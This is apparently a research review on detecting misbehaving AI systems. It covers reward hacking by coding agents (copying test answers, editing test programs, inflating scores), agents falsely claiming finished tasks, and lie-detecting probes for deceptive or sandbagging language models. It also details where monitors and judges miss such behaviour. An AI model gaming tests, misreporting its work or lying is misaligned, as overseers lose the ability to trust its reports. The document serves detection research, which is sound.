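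Current experiments use simpler signs that something unusual is happening inside a model. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained language models to answer questions accurately when a prompt began with the name Alice and to follow an unreliable rule of thumb when it began with Bob. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested many detectors that flag cases whose internal features differ from those in training. Some separated the two behaviours very well on certain tasks, but results were inconsistent between tasks. Like models of normal network traffic, these detectors can flag cases that are unusual for harmless reasons.

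Even an ideal detector might be unable to tell the two reasons apart. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers, which picks a number $a$ and checks whether $a^n$ leaves the remainder $a$ when divided by $n$. Every prime passes for every $a$, but so do a few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers, because of a coincidence among their factors. The smallest is $561 = 3 \times 11 \times 17$. Someone with only the Fermat test could not tell 561 from a prime, just as someone with only the measurements can't tell a fake positive from a real one.

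Better tests for primes do exist. One of them works backwards through smaller powers. Dividing $2^{140}$ by 561 leaves the remainder 67, and

$$67^2 = 4{,}489 = 8 \times 561 + 1.$$

So 67 is a square root of 1 in this arithmetic. With a prime, the only square roots of 1 are 1 and −1, so 561 can't be prime. However, mathematicians used the Fermat test for many years before anybody found a test like this, and there is no obvious way to derive it automatically from the Fermat test. ARC knew of no case where two clearly different mechanisms are impossible to tell apart efficiently. It still gave only about a 20% chance that a general rule that they can be told apart is true and strong enough to rule out tampering with sensors.

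### Using a detector in training

Roger and colleagues mainly want to stop developers from accidentally rewarding tampering. In their plan, people would rate an AI system's work from a report on everything it did and what followed. A detector would lower the reward if the system had tampered with any part of that process. The plan suits tasks such as running a power plant, where people can measure the important results soon and cheaply. It would help much less with research whose value nobody can judge until it is finished.

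Commenters on Greenblatt's post doubted that the plan would still work once a system was trained against the detector. One objected that such training rewards undetected tampering as well as not tampering, and that a sufficiently capable system would learn to avoid being caught. Another expected the system to find new behaviour that has most of the benefits of tampering but falls just outside the detector's definition. The authors replied that they hope high ratings caused by tampering look clearly different inside the model from other high ratings, so that a method based on its activations could recognise tampering without constant updating. The benchmark can't be used to resolve this disagreement, because Roger and colleagues used fixed data and never trained anything to evade their detectors.

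Another objection was that the line between tampering and acceptable behaviour may be blurred. If people rate an AI system's answers, flattering them a little is close to pleasing them with good work. Greenblatt concedes that there is still no precise definition for deciding whether a dataset has the structure the method needs. Without one, a developer can't check in advance whether a new task is more like the vault or function correctness.

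It might be simpler to ask a capable language model whether a result is genuine. Asking GPT-4 would solve the stories dataset by construction, because GPT-4 supplied its true labels. One commenter expected language models to understand people well enough to make such judgements, and the authors thought it quite plausible that simple methods like this would work even for powerful systems. They were less hopeful about work that people don't understand at all, such as the design of a new protein. A model that has learned from human writing might then answer as the human simulator would, and report what people would believe about the protein.

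## Reward hacking and silent failures by AI agents

The measurement-tampering datasets imitate an AI system that fakes evidence of success. Coding agents, which are language models that can run commands and edit files, sometimes fake such evidence without anyone setting them up to do it. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on a test or training signal without doing the intended task.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave agents 154 hard programming problems. Each problem came in a folder with its description, a file for the solution, a file of test cases with the expected answers, and a program that runs the tests. An agent is supposed to write a program that works for any valid input, but it can also pass by copying the expected answers into its solution, writing a solution that looks them up in the test file, or editing the testing program so that it always reports a pass.

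### Where labelled hacks come from

Researchers often get labelled examples of reward hacking by asking a model to cheat. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines eleven public datasets and runs its main tests on six. In four of those six, the dataset creators prompted models to produce the hacks, and a fifth mixes prompted and spontaneous hacks.

The sixth comes from an arithmetic game in which the agent can rewrite the program that checks its answer. Quan and colleagues label a run as a hack exactly when one particular check is missing from the rewritten program, so a run in which the agent cheated some other way would not count.

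A prompted hack may also differ from one that a model discovers by itself. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) cites a finding by Li and colleagues that monitors trained on prompted hacks often fail to generalise to hacks that arise during training.

### Unflagged runs in EvilGenie

Gabor and colleagues looked for hacks in three ways. They withheld up to ten test cases per problem, because copied answers should fail on new inputs. They checked whether the agent had changed or deleted the test files, and they asked language models to judge each solution. A person then reviewed the 27 flagged cases. The researchers spot-checked some of the other solutions and assumed the rest were clean.

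This limits what the benchmark can show about the judges. The 308 solutions used to compare them included 12 known hacks, and GPT-5 missed two of them. But a judge that cleared a hack every method had missed would be marked correct. Gabor and colleagues think it unlikely that many bad solutions both passed all the tests and fooled the judges.

The held-out tests flag only solutions that pass every visible test, but a hack can fail some visible tests. On the 145 well-specified problems, Anthropic's agent Claude Code copied test answers three times. At least two of those solutions failed some visible tests, so only the judges could have caught them.

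Some shortcuts also got past the held-out tests. On well-specified problems, three of Claude Code's solutions passed every test without solving the general problem. Gabor and colleagues call these heuristics and count them separately from hacks. Google's Gemini CLI once edited the testing program, although its solution was correct. The other nine problems had faulty tests, which might accept only one of several right answers. On those, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex each produced one hack that passed every test.

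Failing a held-out test doesn't prove that an agent cheated, either. Of the 14 solutions that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one, seven were hacks, three were heuristics, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed a special case. *Countdown-Code* (2026) makes the same distinction but counts hacks only among solutions that pass the visible tests, because a failed hack earns no reward. That rule would exclude most of Claude Code's copied answers on the well-specified problems.

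Gabor and colleagues later compared ten models, with GPT-5 as the only judge and no held-out tests. Measured hacking fell over time among Anthropic's reasoning models. The researchers warn that hacking may have moved to harder tasks. It may also have become harder for GPT-5 to recognise.

### One source removed at a time

Quan and colleagues held out datasets instead of attack families. They trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a run was a hack. They did this six times, each time leaving one dataset out of training and testing on it.

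MALT and TRACE contain long records of agents using software tools. The other four sources, which contain shorter exchanges, are the arithmetic game, two collections named after their creators (Jozdien and Matonski), and School of Reward Hacks, whose tasks each specify a measure that is easy to exploit.

| Source left out | Cases | AUROC before training | AUROC after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic game | 334 | 0.969 | 0.999 |
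| Jozdien | 1,605 | 0.745 | 0.984 |
| Matonski | 100 | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| MALT | 419 | 0.881 | 0.937 |
| TRACE | 517 | 0.716 | 0.742 |
| School of Reward Hacks | 2,046 | 0.869 | 0.729 |
| Average of the six | | 0.859 | 0.895 |

Training helped on five of the six sources, but the higher average depends on Jozdien. Without it, the average would have fallen by 0.005.

Jozdien and School of Reward Hacks contain the same two broad kinds of hack, gaming a test and gaming a measure of style. When either dataset was left out of training, the other was still included, yet the detector improved greatly on Jozdien and got much worse on School of Reward Hacks. So two hacks can belong to the same category without sharing the features a detector learns. The training set was also smallest when School of Reward Hacks was left out, which may explain some of the drop.

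The drop may depend on the training method too. When Quan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward accurate probabilities, AUROC on School of Reward Hacks rose from 0.862 to 0.879, but the gain was not statistically significant.

The original training also made the detector more confident in some of its errors. On TRACE, its accuracy was about 57% both before and after training, but a standard penalty for confident errors rose from 0.82 to 3.71. A developer who reviewed only the uncertain cases would miss many of those errors.

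Changing the answer format had an even larger effect. Quan and colleagues trained one detector on datasets with free-form responses and another on datasets with multiple-choice answers, then tested each detector on both formats.

| Training data | AUROC, free-form | AUROC, multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|
| No training on hacks | 0.783 | 0.587 |
| Free-form | 0.997 | 0.445 |
| Multiple-choice | 0.492 | 0.999 |

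A developer who tested only on the training format would think the problem was solved. The format may not be the whole explanation, because the behaviour also differs between formats. Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) appears only in the multiple-choice data.

Quan and colleagues note that the labels come from the original datasets, so a source with more labelling errors may look harder than it is. Some of the clean examples answer different prompts from the hacks, and a detector could exploit differences in style unrelated to hacking. They also trained only one model.

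### Which hacks share features

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between sycophancy, needlessly long answers and gaming of code tests. They trained one language model to find answers that a reward model overrates. (A reward model predicts which answers people will prefer, and developers use its scores to train other models.) They also trained a detector to recognise those answers from the reward model's internal activations, so that they could reduce the reward for suspected hacks.

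Detectors trained on sycophancy worked well on long answers, and vice versa, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.77. This is close to the 0.79 scored by a detector trained and tested on long answers. Detectors transferred less well to or from code gaming, with AUROCs of only 0.55 to 0.62, although a detector trained and tested on code gaming scored 0.84.

Beigi and colleagues explain this by where the hacks appear in the reward model's activations. Sycophantic and overlong answers lie close together, and code gaming forms a separate cluster. This fits the idea that a detector transfers between two failures when they share a feature it can use. Flattery and padding both make an answer more pleasing to read, which copying test answers doesn't necessarily do.

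These behaviours generalise to new tasks more easily than the detectors do. Training a model to game code tests raised its rate of sycophancy from 36% to 59%, even though nobody rewarded it for sycophancy. A developer who catches a model gaming code tests therefore has reason to suspect sycophancy too, but can't rely on the detector for code gaming to find it.

### Judges that were never trained on hacks

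Instead of training a detector, a developer could ask a general-purpose language model whether each run looks like cheating. This judge has not been trained on a set of caught hacks, so gaps in that set should not limit it. It may also understand the task well enough to recognise a kind of cheating that nobody has labelled.

Quan and colleagues' results give this argument some support. The best of the six untrained judges they tested had an AUROC of 0.962 on all the sources pooled. Pooling can inflate a judge's score if one source has easy hacks and another has easy clean runs, but this judge's average over the separate sources was still 0.943. That is higher than the 0.895 of the small trained detector, which used a weaker model and was given shortened transcripts.

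The four strongest judges with results on every source did much worse on MALT and TRACE. The table gives their accuracy and that of the weakest judge.

| Judge | Four other sources | MALT and TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 96.1% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.9% | 82.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91.9% | 81.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 88.3% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 73.6% | 83.0% |

The four strongest detectors lost between 10.7 and 15.9 percentage points of accuracy, and their recall fell by 25 to 28 points. This matters in practice because a company monitoring its agents would have long records of tool use. But MALT and TRACE also differ from the other sources in their kinds of hack, their labelling and how their creators obtained the hacks, so Quan and colleagues don't attribute the gap to length or tool use alone.

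Caught hacks can still influence an untrained judge. Gabor and colleagues' prompt lists known tricks such as reading the test file and copying outputs, and Quan and colleagues' prompt mentions tampering with tests and exploiting tools. The models' original training data presumably also included descriptions of famous hacks. Language models verified the labels in two of Quan and colleagues' six sources, so a judge can score well on those labels by making the same mistakes as the model that checked them.

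Kezendirane tested judges on a hack that no prompt described. An agent had to check four orders against delivery records, and its visible score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. The prompts described two ways to cheat, which were removing unfinished orders from the list and marking orders complete without checking them. The hack they left out was adding extra orders and completing those. An agent that has finished two of the four required orders can add and complete two others, which raises its score from 50% to 67%.

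Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite flagged all ten scripted examples of the two known tricks. It flagged none of the five examples of the new one, and none of 25 more in a repeat test. Defining manipulation in the prompt as any action that raises the score without real progress made no difference. In the repeat test, 82 of Gemini's 100 explanations mentioned the extra orders, so it usually identified what the agent had done but did not classify it as cheating.

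A much weaker model, with 8 billion parameters, flagged all 25 new cases and none of 25 honest failures when it had the full record of actions. But every explanation it gave was wrong, because each described a removal of required orders that had not happened. The model may have reacted to any change in the list, in which case its success on this trick would not carry over reliably to others.

Kezendirane used one artificial task and a small version of Gemini with minimal reasoning. A stronger judge might work out how the extra orders affect the score, and prompting it to recalculate the score without them might also help. Still, the experiment shows that avoiding biased training labels is not enough. A judge can miss nearly every instance of an unfamiliar hack, and its results on familiar hacks don't predict this.

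### When only the actions are visible

Judges can often read the agent's written reasoning, where the agent may say that it plans to cheat. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) measured how much seeing this reasoning helps. They took tasks from public benchmarks, added an instruction to find ways around the tests, and collected 3,632 hacks by three leading models in 331 tasks. GPT-5.4 then scored three versions of each hack, along with 2,352 honest runs.

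| What the judge could read | AUROC | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Full record, including the instruction to cheat | 0.97 | 82% |
| Reasoning reworded to remove mentions of hacking | 0.95 | 62% |
| Actions and their results only | 0.92 | 44% |

The AUROC falls only slightly, but the judge misses more than half of the hacks when it has to rely on actions. The first row is also too favourable, because the record included the instruction to cheat. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) found that simply counting words in the first two entries could separate these hacks from clean runs with an AUROC of about 0.97.

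Rewording did not remove all the clues either. In about a third of the reworded hacks, the agent still referred to its assignment to cheat. Belenky and colleagues dropped those runs and trained a small neural network on the rest. With the agent's reasoning visible, the network had an AUROC of 0.947 and found 83% of hacks at a 5% false-positive rate. When they removed the reasoning at test time, recall fell to 9%. A second network, trained only on actions and their results, had an AUROC of 0.763 and a recall of 23%.

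The actions therefore contain some evidence of hacking, but much less than the reasoning. The action-based network could recognise agents that searched for the program checking their work, but it missed hacks in which the agent mostly listed and opened files, which honest agents do too. Combining the two networks would add little, because the action-based network found only 7 of 167 hacks that the other had missed, and it added 43 false alarms.

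Belenky and colleagues also found signs that the small network and the GPT-5.4 judge rely on the same evidence. Deleting the two actions that mattered most to the network lowered the judge's AUROC from 0.951 to 0.930, while deleting two random actions lowered it only to 0.949. This finding is weak, because the difference between targeted and random deletion disappeared when they deleted five actions. If the two detectors do rely on the same evidence, a developer can't assume that very different detectors will miss different hacks.

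The agents in these experiments were instructed to cheat and had little reason to hide it. An agent whose hack goes uncaught may never mention cheating in its reasoning, so the results based on actions alone probably better indicate how many such hacks a detector would find.

### Failures by omission

An agent can fail without doing anything suspicious or causing an error. For example, it may stop before the task is done and write a polite closing message. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied these *silent failures* in simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. They judged each run by the final state of the database, so a failure counted even if nobody would have noticed it.

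Of 660 runs, 596 failed. The agent made the goal unreachable in only 66 of these failures and could still have finished the task in the other 530. Those 530 runs contain no edited tests or copied answers for a detector to flag.

Naagarajan and Streif's detector uses no examples of failure. They recorded the agent's internal activations before each step of the 64 successful runs, and measured how far each step of a new run was from that reference. If $h_t$ is the list of activations before step $t$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are their means and standard deviations in the successful runs, and $d$ is the number of activations, the distance is

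$$z_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\left\lVert \frac{h_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right\rVert_2 .$$

A typical step of a successful run scores about 1, and a run's overall score is its largest $z_t$. (When scoring a successful run, they left it out of the reference.)

This detector's AUROC was 0.787, compared with 0.716 for counting the steps. Mistral-24B, a fairly small language model used as a judge, scored 0.433, no better than guessing, and called 99% of the runs failures. A classifier trained on labelled failures, using the same activations, did worse than the distance from successful runs, so knowing which runs had failed was no advantage here.

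The detector does worse on the failures that are hardest to notice. Its AUROC was 0.624 for failures without any tool error. False alarms are also a problem when failures are rare. The published figures imply that the detector finds about 63% of failures at a 10% false-positive rate. If 100 of 10,000 runs fail, it would flag about 63 of the failures and 990 successful runs. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the detector's scores to decide which runs people should review first.

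Labelled failures were more useful in another experiment. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service agents that claimed to have finished a task when the database showed they had not. None of five language-model judges exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, even with the full task requirements, because they tended to mark a task as complete when the agent's closing message was confident. A simple word-frequency classifier trained on labelled cases reached about 0.83 on new tasks. But when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, it scored between 0.66 and 0.70.

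The judges in that study included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. Judges can also do much better on other kinds of tasks. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), the best judge of agents operating phones agreed with human labels 90.9% of the time, perhaps because a phone's screen often shows whether a task is complete.

Building a reference from successful runs removes the need to catch failures first, but someone still has to identify which runs succeeded. Naagarajan and Streif found that their method remained useful when about 30% of the reference runs were unrecognised failures. The method needs access to the agent's activations and a new reference for each kind of task and each new agent. For coding agents, the obvious way to choose successful runs is to take those that passed their tests, but the reference for normal work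 would then include any hacks that passed the tests.

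## Lie detectors for language models

When a customer-service agent says it has finished a task but the database shows it hasn't, the agent may be lying or may have lost track of its work. The database can't distinguish the two, because researchers usually count a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false, and the database doesn't record what the model believes. The wording of a reply may not be enough either, since "I do not know the answer" is a lie only if the model knows the answer.

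A reader can't tell which it is from the words of such a reply, so many lie detectors are probes, which look for signs of the difference in the model's internal activations.

### How to train a lie-detecting probe

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe a standard recipe that comes from earlier work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues:

1. Collect about 200 short statements, some true and some false.
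2. Insert each statement twice as the model's reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
3. Drop the last five tokens (words or parts of words), so that "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth" breaks off before it becomes true or false.
4. Record the activations at one of the model's layers, the successive stages of its computation, and average them over the remaining tokens.
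5. Train a linear classifier to tell which instruction came first.

If $\bar h$ is the averaged list of activations, training chooses weights $w$ and a constant $b$ for the score

$$s = w\cdot \bar h + b, \qquad \Pr(\text{dishonest instruction}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

A developer then picks a threshold, often the score that only 1% of replies to ordinary requests exceed. This step is easy to get wrong. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported recall of at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found that that team's released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole replies. Correcting the threshold lowered recall to 73%.

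Researchers script the training lies so that the labels are certain, since whoever wrote the instruction knows which replies are supposed to be dishonest. To label a lie that a model tells unprompted, someone would first have to find out what the model believed. Instructed lies therefore play the same role here as caught frauds do in tax data. A probe trained on them can detect other lies only if both kinds share a feature that the probe uses.

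The lies a developer cares about may be of a different type from the scripted ones, the model may tell them without being asked to lie, and it will have written them itself.

### Another type of lie

Liars' Bench, a benchmark that Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, can be used to test detectors on types of lies they weren't trained on. It contains 72,863 lies and honest replies by four open-weight models, in seven datasets. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses it this way, training probes on instructed lies and scoring them on three other types.

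The table gives AUROCs from *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) for two probes on Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. The benchmark's own probe reads layer 20, and Al Zami and colleagues trained the other in the same way at layer 40. Both learned only from scripted pairs.

| What the model does | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a false answer because the prompt tells it to deceive | 0.95 | 0.971 |
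| Claims the opposite of its established self-description in a game | 1.00 | 0.972 |
| Conceals that it traded on inside information | 0.93 | 0.338 |
| Picks a wrong answer after the user states a harmful purpose | 0.41 | 0.675 |
| Denies knowing the answer after the user states a harmful purpose | 0.12 | 0.936 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender, after training to do so | 0.45 | 0.524 |

Moving the probe to the middle layer made it much better at detecting false denials of knowledge and much worse at detecting insider trading. A developer with only instructed lies to test on could not have predicted either change, because the probe's scores on those lies are nearly the same at both layers. Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of layer explained only 2.7% of the variation in performance on Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model. But they compared only three layers and averaged over a few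 datasets, which could hide opposite changes like these.

The 0.936 is also less impressive because checking the wording of the replies does almost as well. Of Llama's 139 false denials in that dataset, 125 are worded as denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest replies. Checking for that wording gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using the model's activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all read "I do not know the answer." The layer-40 probe's AUROC on these was 0.779, so it picked up something besides the wording. At the 1% threshold, however, it flagged none of the 139 lies.

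Probes trained on a single dataset averaged 0.983 on the type of lie they were trained on and 0.732 on the other types. Training on five datasets and testing on the sixth raised the average on unseen types to 0.850, which suggests that variety in the training data helps.

Natarajan and colleagues varied the instructions instead. They wrote pairs of honest and dishonest instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and forgery, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets of Gemma 2 9B's replies.

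| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single pair of instructions for all datasets | 0.721 |
| Best pair for each dataset, chosen with the test labels | 0.797 |

Probes trained on each dataset had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore nearly always contain enough information to separate a dataset's lies from its honest replies, although some of that information may be specific to the dataset and unrelated to lying. The standard probe's average is about 0.3 lower, but that difference combines all three gaps, because the standard probe was trained on scripted, instructed statements and these probes were trained on the model's own replies to the same kind of prompt as in the test. Changing the instructions but keeping the scripted text raised the average by about 0.11, even with the best instruction pair for each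 dataset. The study therefore doesn't show which gap lowers AUROC most.

The third row of the table is an upper bound, since a developer would not have the test labels. Natarajan and colleagues also wrote new test scenarios for each of the 16 kinds of lie. The matching probe beat the standard one on 12 of the 16 kinds, but it was among the best three probes on only eight. Matching a probe to a known kind of lie therefore helps somewhat, but it offers little to a developer who doesn't know what kind to expect.

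### Lies that nobody asked for

The standard layer-20 probe did worst on the harm-pressure datasets, where the prompt does not request a lie. These datasets also differ from the training lies in subject and wording, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from the lack of an instruction to lie.

Cooney and colleagues came closer to separating the two. They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something. One version treats the user as a woman. It uses the feminine form when translating "I was very pleased" into French, but if the user asks, its reply is that it has no information about their gender. To build each version, they described the hidden behaviour in an instruction, collected the model's replies, edited them slightly, and trained the model on them without the instruction.

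They tested three detectors that don't read the model's written reasoning. The first was the standard probe. For the second, they asked the model "did you lie in the last message?" and applied a probe to the activations at its yes-or-no answer. For the third, they asked the model 50 unrelated questions and looked for patterns in how likely it was to answer yes. The table gives median *balanced accuracy*, the average of recall and the share of honest replies not flagged. Guessing would score 0.5.

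| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained-in lies | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

If the standard probe still flagged 1% of honest replies, a fall in balanced accuracy from 0.85 to 0.52 would mean its recall fell from about 71% to 5%. A developer could not easily infer this drop from the probe's AUROC of 0.75.

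Cooney and colleagues also gave ordinary models the original instruction to conceal the user's gender. The standard probe and the unrelated questions performed near chance there too, so the change in the type of lie was enough to make these two detectors fail, even without the training. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the instructed version, so its losses probably come from the training. The gap that harms detection most therefore depends on the detector, even within one study.

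Lies that models are trained to tell are still not spontaneous. Cooney and colleagues note that models trained to lie probably still somewhat resemble models following a prompt, and that a model that came to lie for its own reasons might differ more from both.

### Text that the model did not write

The standard recipe puts statements into the transcript that the model might not have produced. Such text is called *off-policy*, while text the model generated is called *on-policy*. Al Zami and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kirch and colleagues, which found that probes perform worse when trained on off-policy text.

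In their own comparison, a probe trained on 550 scripted examples had an average AUROC of 0.778 over the five Liars' Bench datasets that use the ordinary Llama model. Training on 3,285 of Llama's own replies, about half of them lies, raised the average to 0.878. That gain of 0.1 is smaller than the 0.25 their probes lost on unfamiliar types of lie. It may also overstate the benefit of using Llama's own replies, because the second training set was six times as large. At the 1% threshold, balanced accuracy barely rose, from 0.626 to 0.630.

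Lie detectors can generalise poorly even when they are trained on a model's own lies, which suggests that off-policy text is not the main problem. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected lies that models told in 12 settings, such as denying an ability or agreeing with a user's mistake, and trained Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but was only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types, barely better than asking a model without this training.

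These detectors are fine-tuned language models, so the results may not carry over exactly to linear probes on activations. Hopkins and colleagues also found no benefit from combining several types of lie in training, whereas Al Zami and colleagues did. Training on one type did sometimes help to detect another. For example, training on a model's false claims that it could not handle a text-based drawing task helped to detect deliberately bad chess moves, perhaps because both involve pretending to lack an ability. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

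Differences in authorship can also make a detector look better than it is. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, by Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, tested classifiers for *sandbagging*, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. The classifiers worked on numerical summaries of the text. They found 89% of sandbagged replies when the data mixed replies from different models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive replies came from the same model. Nearly all of their apparent success came from recognising which model wrote the text, and they could separate two models' replies even when both were honest.

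### Why strategic lies are hard to label

All these tests need labelled lies. Safety researchers worry most about strategic lies, in which a model misleads its developers or users to achieve something. To score a detector on those, an evaluator must know, independently of the detector, that the model believed its statement was false and meant to deceive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers currently lack examples labelled this way, for three reasons.

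A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may be acting on reflex, like an opossum that misleads predators by playing dead, rather than choosing its answers for their effect on what Alice will believe. To find out, researchers have to vary what the model is told about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

**The model may be playing a role.** Several datasets use prompts that cast the model as someone with a reason to lie. In one scenario from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent, and the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance but added descriptions of the agent's posture and voice, as if writing a story. MASK would label the reply dishonest. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

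**The prompt may change the belief.** Researchers usually test for lying by asking a model a question neutrally, then asking again under pressure, and calling a contradictory answer a lie. This assumes that the model's belief stays the same. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and found that getting it to say otherwise was very hard, but telling it to stop role-playing nearly always made it drop a role from MASK. They conclude that the Qwen prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its statement was sincere.

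Even lies that seem to arise naturally can be interpreted in other ways. In an early version of the harm-pressure test, the prompt asked for only a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it was deliberately obstructing them, which doesn't look like an attempt to deceive.

Some researchers avoid the question of intent by looking only for statements the model believes are false. This gives them more examples, and every strategic lie that consists of a false statement would still count. But they still have to establish what the model believes. Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their labels with access to the correct answers and other background, and about a quarter of the labels changed.

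Errors of this size can make a worse detector score higher. Suppose that 25 of 100 supposed lies are sincere answers from a model whose belief changed under pressure. A perfect detector flags the other 75, so its measured recall is only 75%. A detector that responds only to pressuring prompts flags all 100. If the honest examples come from neutral prompts, it also raises no false alarms, so its score is perfect.

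Sometimes a model is clearly lying because it writes in its reasoning that it knows the truth and intends to hide it. Cooney and colleagues kept only lies where the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. They also checked that the belief affected other tasks. On questions where the user's gender mattered indirectly, their two pairs of gender-hiding models behaved as trained in 60% and 78% of cases on average.

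But this method also selects which lies get tested. If a model lies without writing down what it believes, the lie can't be labeled, so the tests can't show whether a detector would find it. Cooney and colleagues describe the problem as circular, since proving what a model believes is itself a form of lie detection. Their selection also helps detectors that read the model's reasoning. GPT-5.5 Pro, used as a judge with access to that reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained-in lies, far above the other detectors. Cooney and colleagues attribute part of that lead to how they chose the lies.

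Smith and colleagues see more promise in agents because they act as well as talk. If a coding agent deletes a failing test and then reports that it changed no tests, the deletion is evidence of what it knew. But it doesn't show whether the agent planned to mislead anyone or had only learned that positive reports are rewarded.

### Whether lies share an internal signal

But labels for strategic lies may be unnecessary. A model that lies has to keep track of the truth to avoid saying it, so every lie might involve the same internal representation of falsehood or of intent to deceive. A probe that found this representation in scripted lies would then detect strategic lies too.

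Smith and colleagues point out that nobody can confirm that this works without labelled strategic lies, though they don't claim it will fail, and a company would want confirmation before it halted a deployment because of a probe. Similar behaviour also doesn't guarantee a shared signal. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line for another, without having any internal feature for them, because each one can come from a separate search through possible positions. A language model's lies could also arise separately, without a shared internal feature.

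There is some evidence for a common signal. Six of Natarajan and colleagues' probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, gave strongly correlated scores, while probes for harmless behaviour such as joking formed a separate group. The choice of instructions explained about 71% of the variation in performance and the choice of facts only 2.5%, which the researchers take as evidence that probes detect intent rather than content. The result is consistent with that interpretation, but a probe could also be sensitive to the instructions because it has learned to recognise a role. The standard probe often flagged harmless fiction, and it flagged a truthful answer about aircraft safety from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson.

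Al Zami and colleagues tested the idea without using labelled lies. They had each model play 12 deceptive characters and 13 honest ones, averaged the activations for each group, and used the difference as a direction for scoring replies. They also built a *knowledge direction* from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. The first two rows of the table show average AUROC across types of lie. The other rows compare lies with honest denials in the same or nearly the same words.

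| | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on one type of lie, tested on others | 0.732 | 0.716 | 0.746 | 0.559 |
| Role-play direction | 0.916 | 0.810 | 0.921 | 0.453 |
| Same wording: best role-play direction | 0.721 | 0.784 | 0.624 | 0.550 |
| Same wording: knowledge direction | 0.793 | 0.840 | 0.585 | 0.602 |
| Same wording: level that 2.5% of random directions exceed | 0.733 | 0.755 | 0.622 | 0.584 |

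On three of the four models, the role-play direction generalized to unfamiliar lies much better than probes trained on real lies. But with wording controlled, it clearly beat random directions only on Mistral. Much of the apparent general signal for false denials therefore comes from the wording of denials. The knowledge direction did better on Llama and Mistral, and narrowly better on Qwen (the Gemma test had only 34 lies). It may reflect whether the model knows the answer, though the lies and honest denials were also responses to different questions.

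Changing the activations gives a more direct test of whether a direction matters. Llama disclosed an unfavourable fact in 48% of 27 role-play scenarios. When Al Zami and colleagues pushed its activations towards the deceptive characters, that share fell to 20%. Two random directions and the standard probe's direction had no clear effect. The altered replies also took on the characters' manner of speaking, so the push may have caused the concealment indirectly, by changing the style of the answer.

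The ranking reversed on outside data. On eight datasets from Aletheia's Quest, a 2026 lie-detection competition with both prompted and trained liars, the role-play direction averaged 0.705 and a standard probe at the same layer averaged 0.784. The leading entries used more active methods, such as asking the suspect model to judge its own transcript. Simple questioning also worked well in tests by Hopkins and colleagues, in which Qwen3-235B identified lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. But many of those lies contradicted well-known facts, so a capable model could have caught them by knowing the right answer. That knowledge would not help it catch a model lying about its own intentions.

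## When the detector changes which failures occur

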